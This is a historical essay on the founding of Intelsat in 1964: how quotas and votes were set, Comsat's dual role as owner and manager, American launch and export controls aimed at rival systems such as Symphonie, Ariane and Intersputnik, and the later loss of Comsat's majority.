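The Soviet Union did not join. It might have had little reason to join even on equal terms, since most of its long-distance calls were domestic. But the objection about voting was serious. Using telephone traffic as the measure favored the country that made the most international calls, and the Americans and Europeans settled on that measure before the Soviet Union had a chance to propose a different one.

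### The plan to share the satellites with the military

During these talks, the Defense Department was trying to reserve about half of the system for the US government. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had exposed serious weaknesses in official communications, and in July 1963 Kennedy ordered a national network that would work even during a nuclear attack. The military was ready to build its own satellites for this network, but in the autumn of 1963 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara held that project back to see whether Comsat could provide the service.

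Both sides had financial reasons to agree. The Defense Department could pay yearly charges instead of a large initial outlay, and Comsat would have a major customer before its system opened. By 13 March 1964 they had settled most of the terms.

That month American officials described the plan in London, Paris, Bonn and Rome. Their hosts did not react strongly, but doubted that one system could serve both purposes and that the public would accept it. Shortly afterward, the European Conference discussed the plan and decided it was a "political non-starter." Sweden and Austria, both neutral, reportedly said they could not take part in a system with half its capacity set aside for the US military. Chayes thought a deal was still possible if it also gave Comsat the option of launching separate satellites for the government.

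The plan had critics in Washington too. In his May letter to President Johnson, Holifield also warned that the military would lose a year or more waiting for Comsat to choose its satellites, and that the foreign partners might eventually reject the arrangement. As the White House considered its reply, Edward Welsh of the Space Council said Holifield had made a persuasive case.

O'Connell, President Johnson's telecommunications adviser, told him that the plan could drive other countries away and made American talk of a peaceful global system look "hypocritical." Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig, wrote on 2 July that separate military satellites would be better for foreign relations.

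A revised draft of the agreement was still circulating at the White House on 17 July, just before the final conference. The plan was never carried out, and the military set up its own satellites. The European objections mattered, since O'Connell and Hornig both based much of their case on foreign opinion. But Holifield's arguments about delay and doubtful savings would have applied even if Comsat had had no foreign partners, so it is hard to tell how much the European objections contributed to the outcome.

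### What made the agreement quick

The two years included a good deal of preparation. For much of 1963, Comsat was hiring staff and planning its share issue while the Europeans worked out a common position. Only six months passed between the Rome meeting and the signing.

The small number of negotiators helped. Ortona spoke for twenty-two European governments, which probably saved time for the Americans as well. Each country's share of the system affected everyone else's, so if Comsat had negotiated with each government separately, it might have had to reopen one deal after another.

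The American lead made it hard for the Europeans to hold out. If they refused to sign, they would have no satellites of their own for years, while Comsat had already ordered Early Bird from Hughes Aircraft. Marks said that Hughes charged barely the cost of launching the satellite, plus a payment for each month it kept working beyond a minimum, which made it easier for Comsat to go ahead. Other countries signed eight months before the launch, so his claim that they had no serious interest until Early Bird was in orbit cannot be entirely right.

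The Americans also had reasons to hurry. They were competing with the Soviet Union, and new transatlantic cables planned for 1966 could take business from the satellites. Forethought says the US government pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it would choose satellites over new cables wherever either would work.

Even with these pressures, the two sides probably could not have agreed on a permanent organization by August 1964. Formal talks to create one lasted from February 1969 to May 1971, and the result did not take effect until 1973. By then Intelsat had many more members and the American lead was smaller, so the comparison is not exact. But much of the argument was over Comsat's role and the American share of the votes, which the interim agreements had allowed the negotiators to put off.

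## How did voting, ownership and management work under the 1964 agreements?

Under the 1964 agreements, Comsat could pass any routine decision with its own 61 votes out of 100. On 14 kinds of important decision, such as which satellites to build and who would supply them, it also needed 12.5 votes from other members. The other members could block Comsat on these decisions if enough of them withheld their votes, but they could never outvote it. As manager, Comsat also prepared the budgets and recommended the satellites that the Committee voted on.

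### Governments and operators

The governments' agreement contained the political commitments and the voting rules. The operators' agreement, called the Special Agreement, covered payments, charges, contracts and inventions. A government could not join until its operator had signed, and if a government withdrew, its operator left automatically.

Domestic law governed the relationship between each government and its operator, so each country could keep its own arrangement. In Britain the two were barely separate, since the signatory was the Postmaster General, a government minister.

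Intelsat provided satellite capacity to operators and did not deal with callers. Two operators that wanted to connect their networks by satellite still had to negotiate directly with each other over how to divide the call revenue, as they had always done for cables.

### Paying for the satellites

The governments' agreement estimated the cost of developing and establishing the space segment at $200 million. Under the quotas, Comsat had to pay $122 million of this, Britain $16.8 million and Vatican City $100,000. Their ownership shares were "undivided," which meant no country owned a particular satellite or set of channels.

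New signatories had to pay their share of what Comsat had spent on the system before August 1964, with interest, within four weeks of joining. A signatory that fell three months behind on later payments lost its rights. If it still did not pay, the Committee could eventually treat its government as having withdrawn.

The Committee could decide that the system needed more than $200 million. Before the total could pass $300 million, all the signatories had to meet in a special conference. No signatory had to contribute to the increase, but if one declined, the others could pay its part and take over a corresponding amount of its quota. A country could therefore limit its costs, but it would lose some of its votes.

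Members also paid to use the satellites. The Committee set a charge per unit of capacity, normally high enough to cover running costs, recover the capital gradually and provide a return on it. The part that covered capital went back to the signatories in proportion to their quotas, so members whose share of use exceeded their quota paid the others for the use of their capital. If this part came to $1 million in a quarter, a signatory with a 2% quota would receive $20,000 regardless of how much it used the satellites. If it accounted for 5% of the use, it would pay $50,000, which is $30,000 more than it would receive.

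### From telephone traffic to quotas

The annex to the operators' agreement listed the quotas but did not explain them. In October 1967 the United States gave the Committee a paper, now in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, that explained how the negotiators had set them. The negotiators had tried to match each country's quota to its likely use of the system, and relied mainly on forecasts of the long-distance telephone traffic that satellites might carry in 1968. A planning committee of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) produced these forecasts in Rome in 1963, and traffic experts refined them in Montreal in April 1964.

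This method favored the United States. Forethought notes that domestic calls over more than 2,000 km also counted, so the American figure included traffic with Hawaii, Puerto Rico and Guam. *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and INTELSAT* (Shifflet, 1985) describes the forecasts as little more than a projection of existing cable traffic, which put countries with few or no cables at a disadvantage. The American paper called the data preliminary and incomplete. The forecasts took too little account of uses other than telephone calls, and of places where satellites would bring modern communications for the first time.

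The voting shares, which Forethought describes as based on usage, were based on a forecast of usage, and the agreements had no procedure for correcting the forecast. A country whose traffic grew faster than expected would pay more in charges but gain no votes. Quotas changed mainly when a country joined or left, or when a signatory declined to pay for an increase in costs. By 1967 American officials expected a "substantial imbalance" between quotas and actual use within two years.

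When new members joined, all existing members' quotas shrank proportionally. But the newcomers' original quotas could not total more than 17%, so no founder could lose more than 17% of its quota to them. The table shows the annex's figures, which Simsarian (1965) also lists in *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*. The last column shows each quota multiplied by 0.83.

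| Country | Original quota (%) | Share of the $200 million estimate ($ million) | Quota after full dilution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 122.0 | 50.63 |
| Britain | 8.4 | 16.8 | 6.97 |
| France | 6.1 | 12.2 | 5.06 |
| West Germany | 6.1 | 12.2 | 5.06 |
| Canada | 3.75 | 7.5 | 3.11 |
| Australia | 2.75 | 5.5 | 2.28 |
| Italy | 2.2 | 4.4 | 1.83 |
| Japan | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.66 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.66 |
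| Belgium, Spain (each) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.91 |
| Netherlands | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.83 |
| Sweden | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.58 |
| Denmark, Norway, Portugal (each) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Ireland | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| Austria | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| Vatican City | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| All later members together | – | – | 17.0 |

Comsat would therefore keep at least 50.6% of the votes, however many countries joined. Forethought and Shifflet both put the minimum at 50.5%. But Forethought gives Comsat's starting share as 60.1%, which is inconsistent with that minimum because full dilution would have reduced it to 49.9%, just short of a majority.

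### Seats on the Committee

A signatory with a quota of at least 1.5% had its own seat on the Committee, and nine of the original 19 qualified. Smaller signatories could combine to reach 1.5% and share a representative, who cast all their votes. Sweden, Denmark and Norway, for example, had exactly 1.5% between them. The ten smaller signatories held 5.7% altogether, so they could form at most three groups. A signatory or group that had a seat kept it even if its quota fell below 1.5% when new members joined Intelsat.

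A small signatory that found no partners had no vote but still had to pay its share. In the 1967 paper, American officials acknowledged that some of the smaller members were in this position. These countries had no other regular forum within Intelsat, because Comsat had refused regular meetings of all the members.

### Three kinds of vote

The Committee had to try to act unanimously. When it could not, the number of votes required depended on the subject.

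Ordinary decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so Comsat, with 61 votes, could outvote the other members' combined 39. But the Committee also needed a quorum, which required the members present to hold at least 8.5 votes more than the largest member. In 1964 this meant 69.5 votes, so Comsat needed members with another 8.5 votes to attend, though they did not have to agree. Britain alone, with 8.4, was not quite enough. The other members could not reach the quorum without Comsat.

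The stricter rule covered 14 matters:

- the type of satellites and related equipment
- the general standards for earth stations
- budgets, by major category
- adjustments to the accounts of past spending
- the charge for using the satellites
- contributions beyond the $200 million estimate
- contracts worth more than $500,000
- launches
- quotas for countries that joined within the first six months
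- financial terms for countries that joined later
- decisions about withdrawal
- proposed amendments to the operators' agreement
- rules of procedure
- Comsat's pay as manager

Passing any of these required at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, or 73.5 in 1964. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5, so Comsat could not reach that total without some European support. Shifflet writes that Comsat needed about two other countries, but the only pairs with enough votes were Britain with France and Britain with West Germany. France and West Germany together had 12.2 votes, 0.3 too few.

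The European founders held 30.5 votes and could block a listed decision if they stayed together. But if just Italy and Switzerland had sided with Comsat, Canada, Australia and Japan, the decision would have passed with 73.7 votes.

Early in the program, if the Committee had not decided within 60 days, the requirement fell from 12.5 votes beyond Comsat's to 8.5. Suppose Comsat recommended a satellite for the first global system and every European member opposed it. With support from Canada, Australia and Japan, Comsat would have 69.5 votes, which was short of the 73.5 required at first but enough to go ahead after 60 days.

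The special rule applied to fewer decisions than Forethought suggests when it says the rule prevented the Europeans from blocking a decision permanently. It covered the type of satellite for basic global coverage, which the members hoped to achieve in late 1967. It also covered budgets, contracts and launches for that system and for the first satellites planned for 1965. It did not apply to later generations of satellites, or to matters such as charges and the admission of new members, so a united Europe could block decisions on those indefinitely.

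The other members had only 39 votes between them, so they could not pass a listed decision if Comsat opposed it or abstained. On an ordinary matter, Comsat could choose to attend, abstain and let the others decide. The smaller members could therefore only stop or delay things. They could not make Comsat build a satellite it did not want or hire a contractor it opposed.

### How new members changed the arithmetic

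The table compares the votes held by Comsat, Canada, Australia and Japan with the number required, first with the original quotas and then after newcomers had taken their full 17%.

| Decision | Needed in 1964 | The four members in 1964 | Needed after full dilution | The four members after full dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Majority of votes cast, with 69.5 present | 69.5, pass | Majority of votes cast, with 59.1 present | 57.7, no quorum |
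| Listed | 73.5 | 69.5, fail | 63.1 | 57.7, fail |
| Listed, after 60 days where the special rule applies | 69.5 | 69.5, pass | 59.1 | 57.7, fail |

Once their shares were fully diluted, Canada, Australia and Japan would together hold only about 7.1 votes. Comsat would need another 1.4 votes from other members to use the 60-day rule, or even to form a quorum.

But Comsat would also have more possible sources of votes. The number it needed from other members did not rise above 12.5 as Intelsat grew, while the votes those members held could rise from 39 to 49.4. Newcomers from outside Europe could help Comsat overcome European opposition. If newcomers took up their full 17%, Comsat, Canada, Australia and Japan would be about 5.4 votes short on a listed decision. Newcomers with seats on the Committee could make up the difference with less than a third of their 17 votes. Forethought's statement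 that Comsat needed at least some European votes is therefore true of the original 19 members, but would not necessarily remain true as others joined.

### Comsat as owner and manager

As manager, Comsat prepared the yearly program and budget, recommended the type of satellite, arranged research and operated the satellites. The American paper of 1967 describes Intelsat as an unincorporated joint venture. Members made their payments to Comsat, which signed Intelsat's contracts in its own name.

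The Committee set general policy and could give Comsat specific instructions. Comsat had to supply whatever information the representatives needed for their work. Other members could nominate technicians to help assess designs, but the Committee needed Comsat's agreement to choose among them.

Comsat thus answered to a Committee in which it held most of the votes, and it could in effect approve its own work on routine matters. The list of 14 matters limited this power where the conflict of interest was most obvious. Comsat needed 12.5 votes from others to approve its budgets and large contracts, and to set the "appropriate compensation" it received as manager on top of its costs.

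The other members could not dismiss Comsat, because the governments' agreement named it as manager and contained no procedure for replacing it. The American government also kept its powers over Comsat. Shifflet argues that since Comsat managed Intelsat, this in essence put Intelsat under American regulation too. For example, the FCC had authority to approve the technical characteristics of satellites that were 39% owned by other countries.

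### Who would build the satellites?

Comsat normally had to award contracts by inviting bids from qualified companies whose names the signatories had supplied. For contracts above $125,000, the Committee could set conditions for the invitation, and Comsat had to keep it informed. If Comsat expected a contract to exceed $500,000, it had to consult the Committee before asking for bids. It also had to submit its evaluation of the bids and get the Committee's approval before placing any contract above that amount. These rules did not apply to contracts Comsat had signed by 20 August 1964, so the Committee could not reopen the order for Early Bird.

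According to Shifflet, the Europeans wanted Intelsat to distribute contracts in proportion to each country's investment. Article X of the governments' agreement instead required the Committee and Comsat to seek the best equipment at the best price. If bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time, they were also supposed to spread the work among member countries in approximate proportion to each country's quota. The same principle applied to major subcontracts, as long as it did not weaken the main contractor's responsibility for the work.

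Shifflet calls this a small consolation for the Europeans. American companies had most of the experience with communications satellites, so few European bids were likely to be comparable. Even when several bids were equally good, distributing the work by quota would send about 61% of it to the United States. American companies won nearly all the early contracts.

### Sharing inventions and technical data

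The Europeans also hoped to learn from American technology. Under Article 10(f) of the operators' agreement, contracts normally had to require contractors to disclose to the Committee any inventions and data that came directly from the work. Every signatory, and any company in its country, could then use them without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own satellites and related equipment. For example, if an American contractor developed a new amplifier for Intelsat, a French company could use the design in a part for an Intelsat satellite, but the agreement gave it no right to use the design in a French national satellite.

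Technology that a contractor already owned was harder to obtain. If a new design incorporated it, the Committee had to try to secure access on "fair and reasonable terms," but only as far as others needed it to use the new work. For jointly financed contracts that predated the agreements, Comsat only had to use its best efforts to get the results released.

The disclosure rule excluded everything related to launch rockets, which the Europeans needed to put up their own satellites. Forethought lists "free access to all inventions, technical data and information" among the benefits of membership, but this description leaves out the exclusion.

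American export controls reduced access further, and a company that could not see the plans for a design gained little from the right to use it free of charge. Shifflet reports that contractors could not give foreign partners some information because of its possible military use, and that State Department officials pointed to similarities between space and missile technology. In 1965 several members complained that the United States was using military secrecy as an excuse to protect its monopoly. Shifflet does not decide whether they were right. Some of the information was probably sensitive, since rockets that launch satellites can also carry warheads, but the secrecy did protect American companies from competition.

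### Leaving Intelsat or replacing the agreements

A government could withdraw on three months' notice. Its operator still had to pay whatever it already owed, plus a sum for the future costs of contracts that predated the notice. If the two sides could not agree on that sum within three months, the Committee set it. The agreements did not provide for refunding the operator's investment, but a departing country could transfer its rights and obligations to another country with the Committee's approval.

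When a member left, the remaining members divided its quota in proportion to their own unless they agreed otherwise. This favored Comsat, whose quota would have risen from 61.0% to 66.6% if Britain had left in 1964. Threatening to leave would therefore have been a weak voting tactic, though Comsat would have had to worry about losing Britain's money and perhaps its telephone traffic.

The other way to change Comsat's position was to negotiate the permanent settlement. The governments' agreement required the Committee to report on the options by 1 January 1969. These included making the interim arrangements permanent and creating an organization with a general conference and an international staff. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and the members were to try to have new agreements in force by 1 January 1970. The new arrangements had to be open to all ITU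 members, protect existing investments and give every party a chance to help set general policy.

Missing the 1970 target would not end Comsat's role, because the interim agreements stayed in force until new ones replaced them. In a draft paper for the American delegation, Comsat (1969) noted that the interim agreements did not specify when the new arrangements would count as having entered into force. They also did not settle the rights of members that chose not to continue.

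### How much did the voting rules matter?

Forethought reports that the Committee made most of its decisions unanimously. Shifflet says the Committee rarely overruled Comsat, which he attributes to American control of the Committee. In Comsat History's interview *Abbott Washburn*, Washburn, an American who took part in the later negotiations, calls Intelsat in its first six years "very much a creature of the United States."

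Unanimous votes may have had different causes. The members all wanted cheap, reliable satellites in service quickly, so on many questions they may simply have agreed. On ordinary matters, members who objected also had little reason to force a vote they were certain to lose. On the 14 listed matters, Comsat had a reason to consult the Europeans first and change a proposal they might block, so a unanimous vote on a major contract could have followed real concessions by Comsat.

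## How did the United States discourage rival systems, and did it work?

The 1964 agreements endorsed a single global system but could not stop a determined member from building another. The United States could make this very difficult. In the 1960s it had the only rockets available to its allies that could put a communications satellite into geostationary orbit. It also controlled exports of satellite technology, much as it now controls exports of AI chips. From 1965 it used its control over launches and exports to protect Intelsat. Ten years later its allies still had no rival commercial system, but the restrictions had helped France persuade other European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane.

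### The policy of 1965 and its revision

Early Bird's success in 1965 made it likely that other countries would want their own communications satellites, and American companies were the obvious suppliers. O'Connell, President Johnson's telecommunications adviser, submitted a policy for handling requests from these countries, and Johnson approved it. On 15 September, his national security adviser, Bundy (1965), sent the approval to NASA, the FCC and the departments of State, Defense and Commerce in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338*.

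Under this confidential policy, American agencies could not give help that would significantly encourage another country's communications satellite system. They could consider a request for satellite or rocket technology only if the foreign government promised in writing to follow Intelsat's rules. The United States would still provide satellite services for its allies' security needs.

Officials soon worried that the policy would produce the competition they wanted to prevent. Arnold Frutkin, who ran NASA's international programs, warned in May 1966 that Europe might redirect its whole space effort to competing with the United States. NASA's administrator, James Webb, called the restrictions a "political irritant." In November, Edward Welsh of the Space Council predicted that Intelsat would break up unless the United States encouraged regional systems to join it.

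Johnson approved a milder version in July 1967. Under *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (Rostow, 1967), officials could refuse a request for a civilian system if the technology was critical, in time, quality or cost, to developing a communications satellite and they concluded that the requesting country would use it in a way inconsistent with the single global system. A similar test protected the American military satellite system, which the United States wanted selected allies to use instead of building their own. The table shows what the revised policy covered.

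| Officials could refuse | The policy did not restrict |
|---|---|
| Complete satellites and rockets, and their components | Earth stations |
| Detailed engineering drawings | System concepts and descriptions of spacecraft |
| Production techniques, equipment and manufacturing processes | Normal scientific and technical publications |
| Launch services | Information that contractors had to disclose under Article 10(f) of the 1964 operators' agreement |

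The exemption for earth stations suited Intelsat, since every new station could bring it more traffic.

Agencies reviewed requests case by case and enforced their decisions through two existing licensing systems. The State Department's Munitions Control office licensed items on the US Munitions List, and the Commerce Department licensed the rest. Officials could investigate how a country intended to use the technology rather than accept its own account. The same limits applied to launches of experimental satellites, so a country could not avoid them by calling its project an experiment.

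The United States also had a military reason to withhold rocket technology. A separate memorandum of April 1964 restricted help that might contribute to France's nuclear missiles. An official who turned down a French request might therefore have been thinking of missiles, Intelsat or both.

The United States was sometimes willing to help Europe build rockets. In August 1966 it offered rocket parts, technical advice and paid launches to the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), which six European countries and Australia had formed under a convention signed in 1962. American officials hoped that civilian work would draw French money and engineers away from missiles. But NASA avoided answering ELDO's questions about the most advanced upper stages.

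### Canada's domestic satellite

The Government of Canada (1968) said in a white paper that no other recent advance in communications promised the country greater benefit than satellites. It planned a system for traffic within Canada, which posed little direct threat to Intelsat's international business, but American officials were more concerned about the precedent it would set.

In *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968*, O'Malley (1968) told O'Connell that Canada's proposed terms were "completely unacceptable." He argued that if the United States launched a Canadian satellite wholly independent of Intelsat, it would have no way to refuse the Europeans. He wanted Canada to coordinate its plans fully with Intelsat first.

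O'Connell made the same case the next day in the Office of Telecommunications Management's *INTELSAT Conference* (1968). He wrote that launch services were "the one area where the United States can protect its commitments" to Intelsat. He warned that if the United States helped only domestic systems, the French would say the Canadians and Americans had rigged the rules in their own favor. He also thought regional systems would hurt smaller countries, because the heaviest users would design the satellites for their own needs and serve everyone else only when it suited them.

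Comsat was more relaxed about regional systems, even though Intelsat was its main business. According to O'Malley, John Johnson of Comsat wanted to vote for a European proposal under which regional systems would consult Intelsat but not need its approval.

Canada went ahead and set up an operator, Telesat Canada, in 1969. According to a 1972 newspaper report, *November Launching Scheduled*, Hughes would assemble Telesat's first satellite, Anik, in California, NASA would launch it from Florida, and 34 ground stations would use it. NASA launched it that November. Anik was the first domestic system in geostationary orbit. The Canadian Museum of History's *Anik satellite is launched* (2017) credits Canada with the first domestic use of satellites, but the Soviet Union already had a domestic network in a different orbit.

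The United States therefore helped build the system that O'Connell had hesitated to launch. By then it had also adopted the distinction between international and domestic services that he thought the French would resent. The special conditions it set for European satellites in 1971 applied only to international services.

### Symphonie

In June 1967 France and West Germany merged two national projects into Symphonie, which was to put two communications satellites over the Atlantic. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), each could relay two television channels or several hundred telephone calls. One transmitting antenna would cover Europe, the Middle East and most of Africa, and the other northern South America, the Caribbean and part of eastern North America.

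The two governments wanted to catch up with American technology and win more Intelsat contracts. The CIA thought France in particular also wanted more influence in international space communications. French officials talked about linking French-speaking countries and sending educational programs to Quebec.

At first the partners called Symphonie purely experimental, partly to qualify for American help. Within months, French officials were saying unofficially that it was the first stage of an operational system. In late 1968 one of them said France had dropped this idea but might build an operational successor.

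In October 1968, NASA replied to the partners' request for a launch. It was willing to provide the rocket if both sides could agree that the project was experimental. *Europeanization of Space* (Venditti 2019) explains that this meant the satellites could not carry regular commercial or government traffic or broadcasts.

Some French officials at first welcomed the American reply. An American embassy cable attached to the memo from the Office of Telecommunications Management reports that Robert Aubinière, the head of the French space agency, personally thought it was good. A foreign ministry official also welcomed it, though he regretted that it seemed to exclude regular government traffic. But Symphonie's directors concluded that the Americans would not launch a commercial satellite for them, and they kept to their plan to use a European rocket. Later accounts make the reply sound like a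 flat refusal. *The genesis of Ariane 1*, by ArianeGroup, which makes the Ariane rocket, says the United States would not launch Symphonie without a "draconian non-compete clause."

That rocket was Europa II, which ELDO had approved in July 1966, a year before the Symphonie agreement. It could lift only about 400 pounds into geostationary orbit, so the designers had to reduce Symphonie's transmitting antennas from three to two. In November 1971 Europa II exploded soon after launch, and in April 1973 the Europeans canceled it.

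France and West Germany then asked both the United States and the Soviet Union to launch Symphonie. The Soviet space agency said it could not do so before 1976, while NASA could offer 1975. In an agreement of June 1974, France and West Germany confirmed that Symphonie was experimental and promised to follow Intelsat's decisions if they put it into regular service. NASA launched the satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* describes the contract as allowing only experimental and humanitarian uses, but the clause on regular service also left room for commercial use if the two countries followed Intelsat's decisions.

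### The launch terms of 1970 to 1972

While Symphonie was under construction, the United States changed its general terms for launching European satellites several times. In October 1969 NASA invited Europe to help develop the Space Shuttle and other projects that would follow the Apollo moon landings. Its administrator, Thomas Paine, hoped Europe would give up its own rocket and spend the money on these projects. European negotiators replied that they could not afford both, and that if they joined, they would need guaranteed American launches, including for commercial satellites that might compete with American ones.

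Meanwhile, Intelsat's members were settling the rules for separate systems. The 1971 treaty permitted these systems if they were technically compatible with Intelsat and did not cause it significant economic harm. The Europeans wanted to know what the United States would do once Intelsat had considered a European satellite.

| Date | When the United States would launch a European satellite for international service |
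|---|---|
| October 1970 | Unless Intelsat made a finding against it, however the United States had voted |
| February 1971 | Only if two-thirds of the members voted for it |
| September 1971 | If Intelsat recommended it or the United States had supported it there; otherwise the United States would decide each case |
| October 1972 | The September 1971 terms, extended to all countries |

The stricter terms of February 1971 followed pressure from Comsat and the American aerospace industry. At a White House meeting that August, U. Alexis Johnson, the under secretary of state, proposed terms close to the final ones. According to George Low's notes in NASA's *Items of Interest* (1971), two of President Nixon's advisers called the proposal a "blatant U.S. veto." They also wanted to sell Europe rockets that it could launch from its own soil for any peaceful purpose. Johnson answered that Comsat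 and Senator John Pastore would not accept this.

His letter to the Europeans of 1 September 1971 did offer rockets for launch from foreign sites, but on the same conditions as launches from American ones. European customers would pay what comparable private American customers paid, and NASA would schedule their launches on the same basis as its own. Europe no longer had to join the post-Apollo projects to qualify. The United States also expected to support a sample system that the Europeans had described, because it would do Intelsat "measurable, but not significant, economic harm."

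By late 1971, a system confined largely to Europe had a good chance of an American launch, but a wider one did not. In June 1972 U. Alexis Johnson said the United States would not support a system covering the whole European Broadcasting Area, which included North Africa and the eastern Mediterranean. This seriously limited France, which wanted to reach its former colonies.

In October 1972 the White House's *Launch Assurance Policy* (1972) extended the European terms to all countries. The United States promised paid launches on a "non-discriminatory" basis for peaceful satellites that were consistent with international agreements. This was far more generous than the 1965 policy, but the United States kept its discretion over whether to launch international satellites that Intelsat had not recommended. The White House's *Space Assistance and Cooperation Policy* (1982) replaced the directive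 behind the policy.

### Did the restrictions cause Ariane?

Ministers from ten European countries approved Ariane in Brussels on 31 July 1973. André Lebeau, a former president of the French space agency, later argued that they would never have done so if the United States had sold the two Symphonie launches without special conditions. Venditti quotes a 1974 memorandum to Nixon suggesting that more generous launch terms might weaken European interest in the rocket and possibly lead Europe to cancel it. The memorandum came after the decision, so it is better evidence that the restrictions helped to keep the project going than that they started it.

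The order of events also weakens the idea that the restrictions were the main cause. Europe had begun work on a rocket before Intelsat existed, and it approved a geostationary version more than two years before NASA stated its terms for Symphonie. It chose Ariane after those terms had become easier.

France had its own reasons to continue. Venditti cites a 1970 French government paper that called it unrealistic to develop satellites without the means to launch them. French officials wanted to use satellites for television and radio without depending on another country, and engineers did not want their work on Europa to go to waste. That November, France, West Germany and Belgium warned the other Europeans that they would build a rocket on their own if necessary. In December 1971, the European countries agreed to prefer European rockets as long as they cost at most 25% more than comparable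 foreign ones.

The new rocket also looked commercially promising. A British minister told Parliament that the French expected each one to cost about £6.3 million and lift 750 kg into geostationary orbit, or about £8,400 per kilogram (Hansard, 1973). The two American rockets he listed came to about £11,400 and £11,800 per kilogram. But the French figure was an early estimate of the cost per rocket and excluded development costs.

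France still needed partners to pay 40% of the cost, according to GPS Daily. West Germany had lost confidence after the Europa II explosion and preferred to work with NASA. Britain had long favored American rockets. When the ministers met on 12 July 1973, they could not agree, so Charles Hanin, the Belgian minister chairing the meeting, adjourned it until the end of the month.

Hanin then spoke to each delegation privately and put together a package. France would get Ariane, West Germany would get Spacelab (a laboratory to fly in the Space Shuttle), and Britain would get a satellite for communication with ships. None of the three projects would go ahead without the other two. NASA had set a deadline of 15 August for a commitment to Spacelab, and Hanin recalled that this American "selfishness" helped him get an agreement.

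The bargain explains German and British consent better than the launch restrictions do. But the restrictions gave France an answer to the argument that American rockets would be cheaper, because the United States might refuse to launch a European satellite at any price. France would probably have kept pushing for a rocket under any American policy. It is less clear that enough of its partners would have paid for one, and the agreement came so close to failing that Lebeau could be right.

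Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979 from Kourou in French Guiana, where the earth's rotation helps a rocket more than it does in Florida. By the 1990s it was launching most of the world's commercial satellites. Venditti notes that American officials did not take it seriously as a competitor until the end of the 1970s.

### Intersputnik

The United States could not use launch policy against the Soviet Union, which had its own rockets and was already planning an international system called Intersputnik in 1968. O'Connell expected it to place a geostationary satellite over the Indian Ocean that could serve about 90% of the Soviet population as well as India, Egypt, Cambodia and Madagascar. He accepted that the United States could not prevent this but thought an American decision to approve regional systems would make it easier.

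The Soviet Union founded Intersputnik on 15 November 1971 with Poland, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria, Mongolia and Cuba. None of the four countries O'Connell had named was among these nine founding members. Intelsat had 83 members by 1972.

Intersputnik's late start is probably the main reason it stayed small. Intelsat had covered the whole world since 1969, and most of the countries that people wanted to call already used it. A new member of Intersputnik would have gained direct links mainly to the Soviet Union and its allies. Intersputnik's first satellites also had elongated orbits, so they moved across the sky. It did not use geostationary satellites until 1978. India and Cambodia joined later, and Intersputnik still exists, with 25 members in 2026.

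Intelsat kept its lead over Intersputnik because it had offered dozens of countries a working service and a share in it several years earlier. American export controls had little to do with this lead.

### What the restrictions delayed

The restrictions probably did less to delay Symphonie than the project's own difficulties. The partners planned to launch it in late 1969, but by the end of 1970, the CIA reported, they had postponed the launch to mid-1973 and the cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million. They took 16 months to choose a contractor, and they had to keep reassigning work so that French and German companies received equal amounts. The loss of Europa II then left them without a rocket.

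American controls may have added to the delay. In the spring of 1970, France and West Germany failed to obtain several important parts from American manufacturers. The CIA did not explain the failure, but it expected the two countries to lose time developing the parts themselves.

Europe would not have had a regional system ready in the 1960s even without American restrictions. Its governments did not approve a regional communications satellite program until December 1971. They were waiting for the new Intelsat treaty, and the telephone administrations that would use the satellites were unsure of the revenue.

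The restrictions more clearly limited what Symphonie could do. The satellite worked and covered Europe and Africa, but it could not compete for Intelsat's paying customers. The project may still have helped European industry, as the CIA found some evidence that it was helping European companies win Intelsat contracts. The non-American share of these contracts rose from nothing for Early Bird to 6% for the third generation of satellites and at least 28% for the fourth.

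The power to refuse a launch was useful to the United States only while its allies had no other rocket. Each time it attached conditions to a launch, it gave them another reason to build their own, and after Ariane entered service it could no longer protect Intelsat by refusing launches.

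## How did Comsat lose its majority and the management?

The interim agreements of 1964 guaranteed Comsat at least 50.6% of the votes in Intelsat and named it as manager with no end date. The definitive agreements, which came into force on 12 February 1973, removed the guarantee, capped any member's vote at 40% and kept Comsat on as a contractor for only six more years. In October 1967, well before formal talks began, the United States had offered to give up the guaranteed majority, but it tried much harder to keep Comsat as manager.

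### From 11 members to more than 100

Counts for 1964 differ because some give the number of signatures and others the number of countries for which the agreement was in force. A government could sign first and complete its own approval procedures later.

| Date | Number of countries | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 1964 | 11 | Agreement in force at once |
| August 1964 | 15 | Signed at the outset |
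| End of 1964 | 19 | Signed by then |
| December 1968 | 63 | Members |
| 1972 | 83 | Members |
| 1977 | More than 100 | Members |
| 1983 | 109 | Members |

The 1968 figure comes from the Office of Telecommunications Management's *United States of America Contributions to the Growth of Communications Satellite Technology* (1968), and the 1983 figure from Shifflet.

Intelsat's early members were mostly industrialized countries, but by late 1968 many of the 63 members had little or no aerospace industry, according to a State Department paper filed with *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT* (1967), the American proposal for the permanent organization.

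The 44 later members had few votes. By 1968 Britain's quota had shrunk from 8.4% to 7.32%, and the other founders' quotas had shrunk in the same proportion, so the newcomers held about 12.8% between them and Comsat still had about 53.2%. Most members also had no direct connection to the satellites. The system's 23 earth stations were in 14 countries, which left at least 49 members without one.

These countries had more influence in the renegotiation because both the American draft and the final text required approval by two-thirds of the member governments (42 of 63), whatever their quotas.

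### Complaints about contracts

Comsat's two roles gave it conflicting interests. As manager, it advised on what research Intelsat needed, and it could do the work in its own laboratories. Outside contractors received only 13% of the research money in 1968. Under pressure from the other members, Comsat raised their share to 50% by 1972.

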